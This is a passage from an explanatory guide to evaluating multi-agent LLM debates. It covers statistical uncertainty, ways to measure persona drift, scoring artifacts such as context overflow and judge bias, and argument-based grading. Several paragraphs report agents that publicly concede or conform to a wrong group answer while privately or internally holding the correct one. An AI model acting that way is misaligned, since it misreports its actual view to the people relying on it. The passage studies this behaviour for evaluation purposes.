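The formula treats the questions as independent, but they often aren't. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, looked at a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the estimated uncertainty in a model's score, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions.

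Testing the effect of personas in general requires many persona pairs, with each pair treated as one observation in the analysis. Thousands of questions put to a single pair, such as an auditor and an architect, can only establish how that pair behaves. Averaging over models has a similar limit when they all answer the same questions. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* averaged over 23 models, which is better evidence than one model on 100 questions, but all 23 answered the same 100. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating some comparisons with a second set of questions. For teams of different models, debate scored 1.04 points lower than voting on the first set and 0.93 points lower on the second.

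Repeating each debate several times also helps, because some of the noise comes from the models' random choice of words. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this noise. At temperature 0, a model may always get right a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get wrong a question it used to get right 40% of the time. That turns the randomness within each question into larger differences between questions, which repetition can't average out.

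### Four ways to measure drift

The experiment can also measure drift, ideally by asking questions in a copy of the conversation so that they don't affect the debate. The examples below use the circle question, with the auditor assigned to defend the wrong answer, 3. The examples of actions use a fund manager.

| Measure | Justified persuasion that looks like drift | Change of style that looks like drift |
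|---|---|---|
| Private and public answers | the auditor follows the path of A's centre and switches to 4 | it writes "a fair point", and a scoring model records a concession |
| Repeated questionnaire | its agreement with "the answer is 3" falls from 5 to 1 | it now avoids extreme ratings and chooses 4 instead of 5 |
| Embedding distance | it now describes checking hidden assumptions as one of its principles | it gives its old principles as a list |
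| Actions | the manager sells a stock after learning that its emissions figures were false | it splits one purchase into five, which changes a count of trades |

In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), each agent filled in a private line with its best estimate and a public line for the group to read. Asking for both in one reply might suggest to the model that they should differ, so it is probably better to ask for the private estimate in a separate question.

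A debater's public and private answers measure different things when it has an assigned side. An auditor that publicly defends 3 but privately answers 4 has kept its side, while one that publicly concedes but still privately answers 3 has left its side without changing its answer. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compared public and off-the-record answers from pairs of agents with opposing roles. The researchers first checked how often each pair took the same public stance, to make sure the roles produced any disagreement.

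A private answer may still not be the agent's own view. The agent could be summarizing the discussion or repeating an earlier concession for consistency. To check, *Believed but Not Said* (2026) asked agents for their own answer, both with and without their earlier messages anonymized, and for the group's conclusion. In 13.7% of cases, an agent gave the true answer as its own while reporting that the group had settled on the false one, so private answers weren't just summaries.

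*Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal representations of agents whose scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong answer to a question that required an intermediate fact. Agents that gave in still represented their original intermediate fact, which suggests that counting changed answers doesn't separate agents that the group persuaded from agents that merely went along. Hiding the agent's own earlier answer raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8% to 89%, so every arm of a test has to show the agent the same kind of history.

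Recording only the answers also misses gradual changes, because an agent whose confidence in option A falls from 95% to 55% still answers A. Qian therefore recorded the probabilities that the models assigned to each option, as well as the option they chose.

A developer can use an answer key to check whether a debater's new answer is better, but not whether the argument justified the change. To test that, the developer can rerun the turn with a flawed argument of the same length and confidence. A debater that changes its answer only for the sound argument is responding to reasons, while one that changes it for both is giving way regardless of whether the argument is sound.

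A debater can rate the same questionnaire statements after every turn, as in Ko and Geiping's debates, though self-reports can miss changes that a reader would see. The questionnaire should include statements on both sides of an issue, such as "I support free college" and "I oppose free college". A debater that has only become more agreeable will then agree more with both, and the changes will cancel out in its overall score.

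*Embedding distance.* Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, measured persona drift in conversations between two agents by comparing embeddings, which are vectors that represent texts. Before the conversation, they asked a persona about its principles, its way of coping with stress and its motivation. They then repeated the questions at later turns. If *A*₀ is the baseline reply to a question, *A*ₜ the reply at turn *t*, and *E* the embedding, then

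driftₜ = 1 − cos(*E*(*A*₀), *E*(*A*ₜ)).

For example, if the baseline vector is (1, 0) and the later one is (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and the drift is 0.2. Drift ranges from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 2 for opposite ones. It equals half the squared distance between the vectors after both are scaled to length 1.

Luo and Laban ask the questions in separate calls at temperature 0, with the persona and the conversation so far in the input. They assume that rewording a reply hardly changes its embedding. If that assumption fails, the score measures style. The score can also miss a real change, because "the answer is 3" and "the answer is 4" are almost the same text.

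They used the score to compare two ways of presenting the conversation to an agent. One gave every agent the same speaker labels, and the other relabelled each turn as the agent's own or its partner's. Relabelling lowered the average drift by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and the question. Differences that small need a baseline, such as the score after an equally long conversation about something irrelevant. The score also has no direction, so it can't show whether the auditor moved towards the architect, which Ko and Geiping's partnerward pull is meant to measure, or back towards the model's default character.

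An agent's actions are the measure least affected by its style, which is why the fund-management experiments scored trades rather than messages. The score has to compare each action with the goal, not with the agent's earlier habits, or an agent that corrects a mistake will appear to drift. It should also be based on the facts the agent had at the time. Asking the agent separately to state its goal helps distinguish drift from lack of skill, since some of the fund managers could name the right goal but still failed to sell the wrong stocks.

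### Errors that look like results

A debate's transcript grows every round, and it can exceed the *context window*, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, this left some models with no room to write a final answer, and the scoring program marked the empty replies wrong. As a result, debate appeared to trail voting by 1.84 points. Leaving out the affected runs reduced the gap to 0.30 points, and rerunning them with a larger window reduced it to 0.06. The errors came from only five models, all of which reasoned at great length. One of them scored 24% on graduate-level science questions with a small window and 82% with a large one.

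The context window must hold at least as many tokens as the number of agents times the number of rounds times the token limit per turn. Two debaters who write up to 20,000 tokens a turn for three rounds need 120,000 tokens, far more than the 16,000 to 32,000 tokens that caused the problem. Publishing the share of empty replies in each arm would reveal it.

A limit on reasoning tokens can distort the comparison the other way, in debate's favor. The software in the same study identified reasoning models by name and missed eight, so those models got about 4,000 tokens for thinking instead of about 41,000. This hurt voting more than debate, because independent answers often ran out of tokens halfway through, while debaters could finish early by relying on their peers' answers. That explains why debate led by 3.2 points on the science questions until the researchers restored the full allowance.

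Debaters also quote each other, so a program that extracts answers can record the wrong one. In "My opponent answers 3, but the correct answer is 4", a program that takes the first answer will record 3. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* counted the last explicit answer instead, but that rule fails on "The answer is 4, although my opponent still says 3". A fixed final line containing only the answer is safer. This matters more in debate than in independent sampling, where there is no opponent to quote.

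Tasks without an answer key need a person or a model to score them, and the choice of model can decide the result. In the biography test in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, personas lowered accuracy by 7.4 points when Google's Gemma did the scoring, but there was no loss when either of two OpenAI models did. Agreement between the OpenAI models was about 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though one was six times the size of the other. Agreement between models from different companies was only 0.32 to 0.57. Two models from one company are therefore closer to one independent scorer than to two, and the researchers gave each company a single vote.

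A scoring model's errors may also differ between the arms it is comparing. Luo and Laban used both a model and human annotators to detect echoing, or role mirroring. For one pairing of models, relabelling the turns raised echoing from 4% to 7% of conversations according to the scoring model, but cut it from 12% to zero according to the human annotators. Anyone relying on the scoring model alone would have rejected a successful fix. People should therefore check a sample of conversations from every arm, without knowing which arm each came from.

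### Scoring the argument as well as the answer

A debater can reach the right answer by a bad argument, or improve its argument without changing its answer. Testers can use the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments to separate the answer from the argument. In the circle question, the *claim* is that A revolves four times. The *grounds* are that its centre travels 8π*r*. The *warrant*, which connects the grounds to the claim, is that a rolling circle turns once for every 2π*r* its centre moves. A *rebuttal* is a condition that would defeat the claim, such as A slipping as it rolls. A debater that answers 4 because "A goes around a curve" has the right claim but no usable warrant.

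Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Redesign*, built a debate around these parts to grade 72 student essays on a scale of 1 to 6. One agent proposed a score, others supplied the grounds, warrant and rebuttal, and a judge decided. All five agents ran on Qwen2.5-72B. Two people then independently labelled every turn using ten kinds of argumentative move, including assertion, justification, challenge and agreement. They settled disagreements by discussion.

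The researchers used *epistemic network analysis* to map which moves occurred together within a debate. In the 20 debates that matched the expert score, agents tended to connect their assertions with elaboration, agreement and justification from the grading rubric. In the 52 that didn't, they more often proposed scores, challenged them and responded without tying these moves to the rubric.

This difference is probably exaggerated. Khatri and colleagues chose the axis that best separated correct debates from incorrect ones, then tested the separation on the same debates. Ten kinds of move make 45 possible pairs, so some separation would appear even if the labels were random.

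They next revised the prompts to require references to the rubric and allowed only the proposing and rebutting agents to suggest scores. Exact matches with the experts' scores rose from 27.8% to 40.3%. Seventeen essays gained an exact match and 8 lost one. If the new prompts made no difference, a split at least that favourable would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The researchers regraded the essays they had used to diagnose the problem, so the gain may be smaller on new essays. They also tested no single agent for comparison, so the gain may not require a debate.

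The arguments changed much more than the scores. Turns containing a justification rose from 52 to 225 out of 360, and turns with an objection fell from 57 to 12. But the 43 debates that still gave the wrong score now had almost the same pattern of moves as the 29 that gave the right one. Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts may have made every debate sound grounded in the rubric, whether or not its reasoning was good.

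The labels record which moves an agent makes, so a bad justification counts as much as a good one. To assess quality, raters would have to check whether the evidence is accurate, whether the warrant supports the claim, and whether each objection gets a relevant reply. They shouldn't know the correct answer, because knowing it would make arguments for that answer look better. The developer can test the raters by planting a false step in some of the arguments without changing the tone or conclusion. If the altered arguments score as well as the originals, the raters are scoring how the debate sounds.
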